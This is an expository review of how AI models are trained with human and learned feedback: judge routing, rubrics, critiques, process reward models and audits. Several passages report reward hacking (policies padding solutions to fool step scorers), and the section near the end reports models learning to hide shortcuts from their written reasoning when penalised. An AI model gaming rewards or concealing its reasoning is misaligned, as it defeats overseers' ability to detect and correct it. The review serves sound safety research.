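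Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure was 46% for changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for changes written by people. These are indirect measures of accuracy. A programmer may accept a harmless suggestion because disputing it would take longer, and the figures leave out every bug the reviewer missed. The same underlying model writes Codex's code and reviews it, so it may miss its own mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks, but they say there is no clean way to measure this directly.

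### Sending some cases to people

A router estimates which cases a learned judge is likely to get wrong and sends those to people. To see why this can work, suppose a team has 1,000 comparisons to label, 700 easy and 300 hard. People pick the better output 90% of the time. The learned judge is right on 95% of the easy cases but only 60% of the hard ones.

| Who labels | Expected correct labels |
|---|---|
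| The judge labels everything | 845 |
| People label 300 random cases, the judge labels the rest | 862 |
| People label everything | 900 |
| People label the 300 hard cases, the judge labels the rest | 935 |

With a perfect router, the mixture beats an all-human dataset and takes 30% of the human work. The advantage depends on the judge being better than people at the easy cases and on the router finding the hard ones. If only half of the cases the router sends to people are hard, the total falls to about 883, which is worse than using people alone.

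A router that relies on a judge's confidence fails when the judge is confidently wrong. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether someone had inserted a bug into code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, models that write critiques still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Written critiques may therefore be a useful signal alongside confidence. When the team prioritized answers whose critiques the reward model had scored highly, reviewers were more likely to find a real problem and saw fewer invented ones.

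*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a router for labelling e-commerce data. The router can have a model answer directly, have the model reason first, or send the case to a person when both automated routes seem likely to be unreliable. The team then uses the human labels to improve the prompts, the router's estimates, the training data and the labelling rules. A team can therefore start with a fixed budget for human review instead of waiting for a large test set. The evaluation covers a single company workflow and treats human labels as correct, although people may disagree when a rule is subjective.

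Doubtful cases can also go to additional learned judges. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) warns that judges with different prompts or underlying models may be near copies of one another, in which case another opinion adds nothing. For example, three judges that all favour longer answers can agree on the wrong answer. The paper also discusses *Cascaded Selective Evaluation* (2025), a method that passes a case on when a judge's confidence is low and guarantees a target rate of agreement with people. Such guarantees depend on new cases resembling those used to set the confidence thresholds, but a policy's outputs keep changing during training.

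### An expert and a learned imitator

For some tasks, only a few people can judge well, and they have time for only a small sample of the outputs. A learned judge then has to adopt these experts' standards. The simplest way to convey them is to put them in its prompt. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, language models labelled pairs of outputs using the human annotators' guidelines and up to eight examples retrieved from a trusted set.

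Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, updated the judge while the policy trained. In both settings, their experiments used a stronger language model in place of human experts.

| | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a 1,000-word story on a given topic | Write a 1,000-word plan for the first experiment in an AI alignment project |
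| Policy and learned judge | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Training prompts | 500 | About 300 |
| Gain from training on the expert's own scores | 39 points | 18 points |

The expert wrote a detailed critique of each output and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. Training the policy directly on these scores took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements, and the result served as the ceiling. Ye and Benton measured every other method by how much of that gain it achieved:

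gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (ceiling − starting score)

For the stories, recovering 80% of the gap means gaining about 31 points.

The baseline trained the policy on scores from the learned judge, which was given the expert's grading instructions. The policy soon over-optimised for the judge's scores, and the expert's scores began to fall. The last version before that decline recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for research plans (about 7 points). Haiku 4.5 was evidently a much better judge to begin with.

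The main prompting method then repeated the following steps:

1. The policy writes new outputs, and the expert critiques and scores a sample of them.
2. The expert model turns ten of these critiques into a rubric, a set of written grading rules for the learned judge. It does this 10 or 20 times, and the three rubrics that agree best with the expert's scores together supply the proxy reward.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy against the proxy for 50 steps.
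4. The expert scores about 100 new outputs. If the average has not fallen significantly, training continues from step 3. If it has, the policy has over-optimised, and the process returns to step 1 to update the rubrics.

The frequent checks matter because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse. But they also take up much of the expert's effort. Most of the expert's judgements went into choosing rubrics and detecting over-optimisation, and few went into teaching the judge.

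Rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gap for stories, using about 3,000 expert judgements. Four rounds of updates helped only slightly more than one round did. For research plans, rubrics recovered about 35% of the gap, no better than the baseline. Showing the judge a few of the expert's graded examples instead of a rubric was mostly ineffective, although giving it separate examples for each story prompt also recovered about 35%.

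Fine-tuning, which changes the judge's parameters, worked much better. The judge first learned to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores for the starting policy's outputs. It then trained on fresh critiques every 250 to 800 reinforcement learning steps, on a fixed schedule, whether or not over-optimisation had appeared.

| Method | Stories: gap recovered | Research plans: gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
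| Learned judge with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics updated from critiques | Up to 35%, with a fiftieth of the ceiling's expert judgements | About 35%, with a thirtieth |
| Judge fine-tuned on critiques | About 80% with as little as a twentieth, 100% with a third | 100%, with a tenth |

Even the smallest fine-tuning run needed 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 more in each round. When the first batch was too small, the judge agreed with the expert less than it had before training. If a human expert spent half an hour on each critique, the first 3,000 alone would take 1,500 hours.

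Ye and Benton also tested whether the later critiques were worth collecting. They trained story-writing policies from scratch against the judges saved after each round. Training against the judge that had seen only the original policy's outputs did not recover the full gap, but training against the judges from the second and third rounds did. The later judges had also seen more critiques, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from using critiques of newer outputs.

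All these percentages depend on the model that stood in for the expert, because it both supplied the feedback and graded the final outputs. They show how little feedback a learned judge needs to imitate that model, not whether readers would prefer the stories. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

### Why critiques taught the judge more than scores

In the story setting, Ye and Benton trained another judge on the expert's scores alone, using as many judgements as the largest fine-tuning run had. The policy over-optimised against this judge within 200 steps in every round. A judge trained on critiques with the scores removed did as well as one trained on the same amount of full feedback, recovering about 80% of the gap.

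The judge can't tell from a score of 62 whether the expert disliked the plot or the clichés, so it may learn a shallow cue, such as length, that happens to match the scores on the current stories. A critique of a clichéd ending gives a reason that also applies to later stories. The course of training fits this explanation. Each update brought the score-only judge back into agreement with the expert on the policy's current outputs, but agreement fell sharply again after a few hundred steps.

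The judge trained on critiques also wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the score-only judge gave a number directly. This may have contributed to the result, but the experiment does not separate the benefit of reasoning while grading from the benefit of richer training data.

To measure agreement, Ye and Benton compared the advantages that the judge and the expert gave to outputs for the same prompt. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers each output's probability roughly in proportion to its advantage under the judge, so for a small update

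change in the expert's average score ≈ η × average of (expert's score × judge's advantage)

where η is the size of the update. Suppose the expert scores four stories 70, 60, 50 and 40. If the judge gives the first two an advantage of +1 and the last two −1, the average is (70 + 60 − 50 − 40) / 4 = 10, and training should help. If the judge prefers the first and last stories instead, the average is zero and the policy gains nothing. In practice the estimate was too optimistic and often predicted improvement while the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that sudden failures, such as incoherent or very long stories, may explain the error.

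They also tried to choose more informative outputs for the expert to critique. One method picked outputs whose scores varied widely when the judge graded them ten times. Another picked those on which the judge and the expert disagreed most. Neither produced a better judge than random selection. Two prompts written from the same outputs differed more in quality than the selection methods did on average, so chance in writing the prompt mattered more than the choice of examples. Selecting by disagreement also saves no expert time, because the expert has to grade the whole pool first.

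The result does not refute Xiong and colleagues' theory, which favours informative comparisons. Their reward model is fitted to all the comparisons it receives, while a prompt has room for only five or ten examples. Ye and Benton did not test selection with fine-tuning, where it might matter more.

Critiques can also reveal when a judge picks the right output for the wrong reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) scores a judge's critique by its overlap with human ones. If the judge makes five points, the human critiques make four, and three match, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4. The score combines them as

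2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

This penalises the judge for valid points that the people missed. The paper also describes a variant that avoids this penalty by having another model check the critique against the two responses, but it depends on that model being right.

Matching critiques requires splitting them into separate points, and a model that does the splitting could favour points likely to match. *EnGRICH* (2026) guards against this by hiding the human critiques and the correct choice from the model. The model must also support each point with an exact quotation from the critique and keep vague or mistaken points.

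### Training on written feedback without scores

The judges in Ye and Benton's experiments learned from verbal feedback but still gave the policy a numerical reward. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the policy directly on verbal feedback in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*. They argue that reducing feedback to a number loses too much information, since a correct but repetitive answer and a concise one full of typos might both score 0.8.

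In their method, the policy answers a question and a reviewer comments on the answer. Training then makes the answer more probable when the policy sees the question and the comment together. The policy learns which kinds of answer attract which comments, and bad answers are useful examples too. To get a good answer, the user puts a favourable comment in front of a new question. An ideally trained policy would then produce each answer with a probability proportional to

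π₀(answer | question) × P(comment | question, answer)

where π₀ is the original model. Suppose it would write three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their chances of earning the comment "correct and clear" are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The products are 0.06, 0.06 and 0.09. After rescaling, the third answer's probability rises from 10% to 43%.

A second stage turns this into a feedback loop. The policy receives new questions along with favourable comments, such as "correct and clear", and writes answers to match. The reviewer then comments on each answer, and the policy trains on the answer paired with the reviewer's comment. If an answer meant to be "correct and clear" contains a mistake, the policy learns to associate it with criticism instead.

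Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and to 38.7% after the second. GRPO, using numerical scores from the same reviewer, reached 38.4%. The reviewer gave the GRPO policy's answers higher scores late in training even though they were no more accurate, which suggests that GRPO had over-optimised more.

The reviewer was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model imitating human feedback. To prepare the data, Luo and colleagues also used correctness to choose one right and one wrong answer per question in the first stage, and scores to decide which comments were favourable. Their tests had checkable answers, so they don't show whether the method would work for short stories. The method also needs a comment on every answer. Each round in the main experiment used 2,048 questions with four answers each, so it needed 8,192 comments, far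 more than an expert could write.

Harmful feedback loops still occurred without the reward. When the favourable comments included praise for brevity, the policy wrote shorter answers, the reviewer praised them as concise, and the answers kept getting shorter until training became unstable. Filtering out comments about length stopped the loop.

### Biased judges and human audits

A learned judge can also favour longer answers, as Dong and colleagues' reward model did. Having the judge grade more outputs does not remove this bias. Suppose repeated grades of one answer vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points. Averaging six independent grades reduces this to about 2 points but leaves a 5-point bonus for length unchanged, and the policy can learn to write longer answers to get it.

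*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* cites evidence that automatic judges favour longer answers and answers in a particular position in the prompt. Developers can detect position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and checking whether the verdict changes. Length bias is harder to isolate because a longer answer may be better.

A high rate of agreement with people can hide these problems. Two judges may each match human verdicts 85% of the time, one with scattered errors and the other with errors that nearly all favour long answers. The second is much more dangerous to train against, so an audit needs to measure the direction of a judge's errors as well as their number. People also disagree with one another, as the InstructGPT contractors did.

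Suppose a judge passes 82% of 10,000 outputs. People check a random 200 of them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge passed 80% of this sample, but people pass only 71%. On the sample, then, the judge was too generous by 9 percentage points, and subtracting this from its overall pass rate gives

corrected pass rate = 82% + (71% − 80%) = 73%

The estimate is higher than the people's 71% because the judge passed slightly fewer outputs in the sample than in the full set, which suggests the sample was a little harder than average.

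The precision of the estimate depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual outputs. Suppose the 200 audited outputs divide as follows:

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 136 | 24 |
| Judge fails | 6 | 34 |

The judge and the people disagree on 30 outputs, and the corrected estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. Using the people's 71% alone would give a margin of about 6 points. If the totals were the same but the judge and the people disagreed on 80 outputs, the margin would grow to about 9 points, and it would be better to ignore the judge.

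The correction fails if the audited outputs are not representative. If a router selected the 200 outputs because the judge had low confidence on them, the judge's errors on those outputs are probably larger than on the rest. An audit needs a random sample that includes cases the judge would normally handle without human review.

A correction for the judge's average error can also go out of date as the policy changes. Suppose the judge scores long answers 18 points too high and short ones accurately. When half the answers are long, the average error is 9 points. If training against this judge raises the share of long answers to 90%, the average error grows to about 16 points, and the old correction is about 7 points too small.

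The auditors' mistakes directly affect the estimate. Unassisted reviewers in Saunders and colleagues' experiment missed 73% of the planted flaws, and auditors who miss flaws in the same way would pass too many outputs. Critiques could help them, but if the critiques come from the judge under audit, they may also lead the auditors to make the same mistakes as the judge.

Even an accurate correction to the judge's average score does not improve its scores for training, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the ranking and GRPO's advantages unchanged. To change what the policy learns, developers have to find out which outputs the judge overrates and use the audited cases to retrain the judge.

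## Feedback on individual steps

Most of the judges described so far give one verdict on a finished output, which doesn't show which part of the work was good or bad. Suppose a model has to find the cost of carpeting a square room with sides of 2 metres, at £5 per square metre. It writes:

1. The floor area is 2 + 2 = 4 square metres.
2. Each square metre of carpet costs £5.
3. The total cost is 4 × 5 = £20.

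The answer is right, but step 1 adds the sides when it should multiply them. Outcome feedback, a judgement on the finished answer as a whole, marks the solution correct, and reinforcement learning then makes all three steps more probable. For a room with sides of 3 metres, the same method would give an area of 6 square metres instead of 9, and a price £15 too low. Step-level feedback marks step 1 as wrong. It also helps when only the last line of a solution is wrong, because outcome feedback would make the correct steps less probable too.

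An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer is correct, while a process reward model scores each step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines a step's score as the model's estimate that the step is correct, given the question and all earlier steps. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several finished solutions or to reward the policy during training. The evidence is much better for picking solutions than for training. A person who spots a bad step can also interrupt the task, which corrects the model without training it.

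### Where step labels come from

The most direct source of feedback on individual steps is people. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) describes PRM800K, a public dataset OpenAI built with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise, and they stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one method. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of test questions.

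Most of the collection ran as a feedback loop of ten rounds. In each round, the latest process reward model scored new solutions, and people labelled the highest-scoring ones that reached a wrong answer. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so the labels were likely to be informative. In a simulation with a large reward model in place of people, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random. Repeatedly retraining the model that chose the solutions, however, was unstable in the simulation and brought no further gain.

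Labelling by hand is slow, and *MM-PRM* (2025) points out that it is especially hard to scale when labellers need expert knowledge. The Math-Shepherd method (Wang et al., 2024) replaces the labellers with a model that finishes the solution several times from a given step and a program that checks the final answers. If 5 of 8 completions reach the right answer, the step scores 5/8 = 0.625. With so few completions, this score is rough and has a standard error of about 0.17.

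The method saves human labour but needs a lot of computing. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) used 15 solutions per problem and 8 completions per step. If each solution has ten steps, that makes 1,200 completions per problem.

A larger difficulty is that the score measures how often a particular model succeeds from this point, not whether the step is correct. Once the carpet solution has an area of 4 square metres, almost any completion will multiply by 5 and get £20. If 7 of 8 do so, the wrong step scores 0.875. A completion can also correct an earlier mistake. Conversely, a correct first step on a very hard problem may score only 0.125 because the model can rarely finish the rest. A simpler version of the method accepts a step if any completion succeeds, so it would accept both steps.

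A third source is a language model that explains in writing whether each step follows from those before it, then labels the step. For the carpet problem, it could write that the area of a square is the side multiplied by itself and mark step 1 wrong, regardless of the final answer. Developers can use a prompt alone to get a model to do this, or train it on labels from people, repeated completions or a stronger model.

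### Combining step scores

To rank whole solutions, developers have to turn the step scores into one number. The two usual formulas are

product = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

minimum = the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

Suppose a process reward model gives the carpet solution's steps scores of 0.10, 0.98 and 0.99. The product is 0.097 and the minimum is 0.10, so either formula gives the solution a low score. The average would be 0.69, which hides the mistake.

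The product of the step scores estimates the probability that every step is correct, provided each score is the probability that its step is correct given that the earlier ones were. It falls as solutions get longer. Five steps that each score 0.97 have a product of 0.86, and twenty have a product of 0.54, although the minimum score is 0.97 for both. The lower product is reasonable if each step really carries a 3% risk of error, but it unfairly penalises long solutions if the judge merely scores steps too low. Lightman and colleagues got their best results from the product, with neutral steps counted as correct.

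The choice matters in training too. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), a paper on finding faults in long processes, compares adding up step scores with requiring every step to be right. If training adds up the scores, a policy that gets 99% of its steps right earns 99 points out of 100 on a 100-step task, but the chance that all 100 steps are right is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If training requires every step to be right, the learning signal almost disappears while the policy is weak. At 95% accuracy per step, the signal is 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.6%, of what adding up the scores would provide. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and shifting weight to full correctness as the policy improves. These calculations assume that mistakes are independent and that one is enough to ruin the result, so they are too pessimistic for a model that corrects its mistakes.

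### Two early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of outcome and step-level feedback for language models, and it found little difference in final-answer accuracy. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often people found a wrong step.

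One such solution was for a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated that he uses six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the six to get the right answer of 12.

The most outcome-based policies in the experiment learned only from whether their final answers were right. The others began by imitating people's worked solutions, which counts as process feedback because the solutions cover every step. Each policy wrote 96 solutions per test question, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

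| Policy learned from | Solution picked by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Worked solutions, then rewards from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
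| Worked solutions, then rewards from a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on worked solutions made the reasoning much sounder but barely changed the share of wrong answers. The process reward model, trained on people's step labels, was hardly better than the outcome reward model. This seems to be because the outcome reward model had learned to check steps too. Its training labels recorded only whether the final answer was right, but its predictions matched those labels less often (77%) than they matched people's step labels (85%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a good step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer.

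The small differences in the last column are not reliable because each figure comes from 200 solutions and the raters often disagreed. The 3.4% would be 0% if both raters had to find an error and 6.8% if one rater was enough.

Lightman and colleagues reached a different conclusion about final answers, using harder problems from the MATH dataset and models built on GPT-4. For each of 500 test problems, a fixed policy generated up to 1,860 solutions and a reward model picked one. The process reward model, trained on PRM800K, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, the process reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

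This comparison was confounded because the outcome reward model had been trained on different solutions, and about ten times as many. To vary only the type of feedback, Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model to label training data for smaller reward models. The small models trained on step labels performed best at every dataset size. Those trained on outcome labels from the large model, which could reject a right answer if the reasoning was faulty, came second, and those trained on automatic checks of the final answer came last. Right answers reached through faulty reasoning therefore explain part of the weakness of outcome feedback, but not all of it. The rest probably comes from the difficulty of locating errors. Most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake somewhere, so marking another one as wrong gives the reward model very little information.

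Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Uesato and colleagues mainly to scale. Uesato's team had step labels for 1,560 solutions, compared with 75,000 in PRM800K, and the simulation suggests that a few step labels are worth about as much as many outcome labels. However, only Uesato and colleagues trained policies on the reward models' scores. Lightman and colleagues left the policy unchanged, so their result shows that step labels produce a better reward model for picking solutions, but not that training against it would improve a policy.

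### Finding the first error

Picking a correct solution doesn't require a judge to know where the others went wrong. ProcessBench, a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, tests this directly. The judge reads a solution to a mathematics problem and has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The benchmark's score, F1, combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions:

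F1 = 2 × flawed × correct / (flawed + correct)

A judge that is right about 60% of flawed solutions and 90% of correct ones scores 72%. One that approves everything scores zero.

According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), Zheng and colleagues found that process reward models usually failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Language models prompted to criticise each step did better. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Fan, Cong and colleagues similarly found that a judge trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored 62.5% on ProcessBench's GSM8K problems but only 7.7% on its hardest set.

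| Judge | Labels it learned from | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Repeated completions (Math-Shepherd) | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | People (PRM800K) | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None, prompted only | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Repeated completions and a stronger model | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None, prompted only | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | Whether final answers were right | 85.2% |
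| o1-mini | None, prompted only | 87.9% |

Apart from the two 7-billion-parameter judges at the top, these judges differ in more than their labels. The most surprising entry is TIPS, the method that Fan and colleagues introduced, because it produced a strong step checker without any step labels. It works as follows:

1. The judge reads a problem and a solution, and writes out its reasoning.
2. It labels every step as right or wrong, then predicts whether the whole solution is correct.
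3. It receives a reward of 1 if this last prediction is right and 0 if it isn't. The step labels don't affect the reward.
4. GRPO applies the resulting advantage to everything the judge wrote, including the step labels.

Reasoning that finds the faulty step usually leads to the right verdict on the whole solution, so training favours careful checking. Fan and colleagues needed only about 3,200 solutions with known outcomes. On a related 4-billion-parameter model, TIPS reached 77.7%, against 61.7% for a recent method based on repeated completions. Training improved the judge's F1 by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning first, but by less than one point when it had to output labels straight away.

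A lower bound from information theory indicates when the method should work:

information about the steps ≥ A − B − C

The left side is how much the judge's reasoning reveals about which steps are correct. A is the judge's uncertainty about the outcome before it reasons, B is the uncertainty that corresponds to the error rate of its final verdicts, and C is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if someone knew which steps were correct. Suppose A is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the judge's final verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, B is about 0.47 bits. If C is 0.2 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps. If C is 0.6 bits, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The bound also doesn't cover whether the judge's printed labels match its reasoning.

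In practice, a judge's verdicts can improve without it getting better at checking steps. Qwen2.5-7B quickly became more accurate about outcomes during training, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues think it had learned a shortcut for telling bad solutions from good ones. A version of the same model that had already learned to reason step by step didn't have this problem. The researchers recommend stopping training when accuracy on outcomes levels off and the judge's responses start getting shorter, which doesn't require step labels.

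### Why DeepSeek stopped using step scores

Finding errors in a fixed set of solutions is easier than judging a policy that is being trained to score well with the judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes process reward models as one of the approaches that failed during the development of R1, a reasoning model trained largely with rewards for correct final answers. The developers found it hard to define a step outside well-structured problems. They also found it hard to decide whether an intermediate step was correct, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labelling could not be scaled up. Finally, using a learned model to judge steps led to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing the task better. Retraining the judge to prevent this took extra computing and complicated the pipeline. DeepSeek still considered process reward models useful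 for ranking finished answers. These findings come from development experience rather than a controlled comparison.

Human labels are likely to become more expensive. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that human evaluation costs more as models write longer reasoning and take more steps.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) measured the reward hacking. They trained small Qwen2.5 policies on mathematics with GRPO. When the product of the step scores was the only reward, the scores rose quickly on a set of hard problems while the number of correct answers barely changed. The policy had learned to write long, neatly numbered solutions full of stock phrases, which the process reward model rated highly even when the reasoning was wrong. Its solutions averaged 0.51 from the process reward model used in training but only 0.03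 from a different one.

Part of the trouble is that the judge is least reliable on harder problems, where the policy most needs help. It separated correct solutions from incorrect ones fairly well on MATH problems, but gave low scores to many correct solutions in harder collections.

### Letting a verifier overrule step scores

Outcome rewards have a weakness of their own on hard problems. In mathematics, a verifier, here a program that compares the final answer with the known one, can supply the reward without a learned judge. But GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and there are G attempts, the chance of this is

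p^G + (1 − p)^G

A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 66% chance of failing all of eight attempts at it. After a full pass through the MATH training problems, Agrawal and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy still failed every attempt on 39.3% of them.

VeriGate uses step scores only in these cases. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the verifier alone decides the rewards. If all succeed, the step scores stay out of use because the problem is already solved. When all the attempts fail, VeriGate adds up the scores from each step to the end of the attempt. It then turns these totals into advantages in the way GRPO does with whole outputs' scores, so that every step gets its own. Suppose two failed attempts have three steps each:

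| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A: score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Attempt A: total from here on | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Attempt A: advantage | +1.86 | +0.36 | −0.97 |
| Attempt B: score | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Attempt B: total from here on | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Attempt B: advantage | +0.36 | −0.64 | −0.97 |

Training makes the promising start of attempt A more probable and both endings less probable, although the verifier gave both attempts zero.

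Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every total for a problem, or multiplying every total by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. A policy therefore can't gain from a style that inflates all its attempts equally, but the proof doesn't cover a style that appears in only some of them. Because step scores are never negative, padding an attempt with plausible extra steps raises the total for every step before the padding.

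The restriction on when to use step scores mattered more than the way of adding them up. The following averages cover six mathematics benchmarks and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores on every problem | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step advantages on every problem | 21.7% |
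| VeriGate's step advantages only when all attempts fail | 27.8% |

The gain was smaller with the 7-billion-parameter policy, from 42.0% to 43.6%. Agrawal and colleagues report it as about 12%, the average of the relative gains on the six benchmarks. Most of that 12% comes from a 30-problem competition on which the policy went from solving two problems (6.7%) to three (10%).

They also argue that VeriGate improves the reasoning itself, because its solutions to the hard problems scored higher with the second process reward model (0.14 against 0.03). This evidence is weak because that reward model was trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, and a model trained on those labels was poor at finding errors on ProcessBench. The policies trained with and without VeriGate's restriction also both solved fewer than 2% of the hard problems.

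### Scoring the turns of a conversation

Each turn of a conversation can serve as a step, but a useful turn may bring no visible progress. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this with eight simulated environments, where a model's tasks included planning a trip around a user's preferences and guessing what the user was thinking of. A language model played the user, and the environment rewarded each turn that made progress.

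Training on these rewards as they stood collapsed. In the guessing game, a good question earned nothing at the time even if it ruled out half the possibilities, so training treated it like a wasted turn. Qian and colleagues therefore varied how they rewarded individual turns and how they scored the conversation as a whole. The whole-conversation score was either the plain sum of the turn rewards or a discounted sum:

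r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is less than 1 and makes early progress worth more. With γ = 0.8, a conversation that earns its only point on turn 2 scores 0.8, and one that earns it on turn 6 scores 0.33. The plain sum would give both a 1.

| Reward for each turn | Score for the conversation | 8-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every turn | Discounted sum | 0.565 | 0.527 |
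| Discounted sum of later rewards | Discounted sum | 0.554 | 0.490 |
| Turn's own reward, rescaled | Discounted sum | 0.534 | 0.515 |
| Same for every turn | Plain sum | 0.508 | 0.466 |

Treating all turns alike and scoring the conversation with a discounted sum gave the best average for both models. Qian and colleagues conclude that the score for the whole conversation matters more than distinctions between turns. Their result is evidence against simple formulas for dividing credit between turns. It doesn't show that information about turns is useless, because the discounted sum depends on when each reward arrived. The turn rewards also measured progress, whereas a process reward model scores whether a step is sound. None of the formulas could distinguish a clever question from an irrelevant one if neither earned an immediate reward.

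The models learned from simulated users. In tests on two of the games, the trained models did even better with real people, because the people gave fuller hints.

### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Lightman and colleagues argued that feedback on steps is safer than feedback on outcomes because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Their argument assumes that the written steps reflect how the model reaches its answer. Uesato and colleagues had already warned that most of the computation happens inside the network and that the written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent it.

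In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training for reasoning that revealed reward hacking. The model learned to hide its intention and continued reward hacking. The researchers recommend against putting strong optimisation pressure on a model's written reasoning.

Google reported a similar effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, its developers accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the reasoning to count shortcuts would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in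 their reasoning.

Google's figures come from a single accident, but they are consistent with the results of the designed experiment and VeriGate's tests. Rewarding a model for its text changes the text, but may not change the behaviour it describes. This risk is greater for private reasoning, which developers read to find out what a model is doing, because the model can take a shortcut and leave it out of its reasoning. The risk is smaller for the steps of a solution that a user can check, since rewording a wrong equation doesn't correct it.

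### How often to check

If step-level feedback is expensive or risky, developers need to know when they can do without it. Emadi's theory treats a task as a chain of H steps. A mistake at step t changes what happens next, but each later step blurs the difference, because good and bad beginnings can lead to similar situations. To tell from outcomes alone whether step t was good, a developer needs at least

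n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

attempts. Here Δ² measures how much difference the step makes at the time, η is the largest fraction of this difference that survives each later step, and ε is the error the developer will accept. The number of attempts grows exponentially with the distance to the end.

With a million attempts, Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, outcomes can provide useful information about steps as far as roughly 110 from the end. With η = 0.7 the limit is about 32, and doubling the number of attempts extends it by only two steps. Checking intermediate steps is far more effective than adding attempts. If all steps weaken the signal equally, evenly spaced checks are best, because they minimise the longest wait for feedback. For a 100-step task with η = 0.7, checks after steps 25, 50 and 75 bring every step within 25 steps of a judgement.

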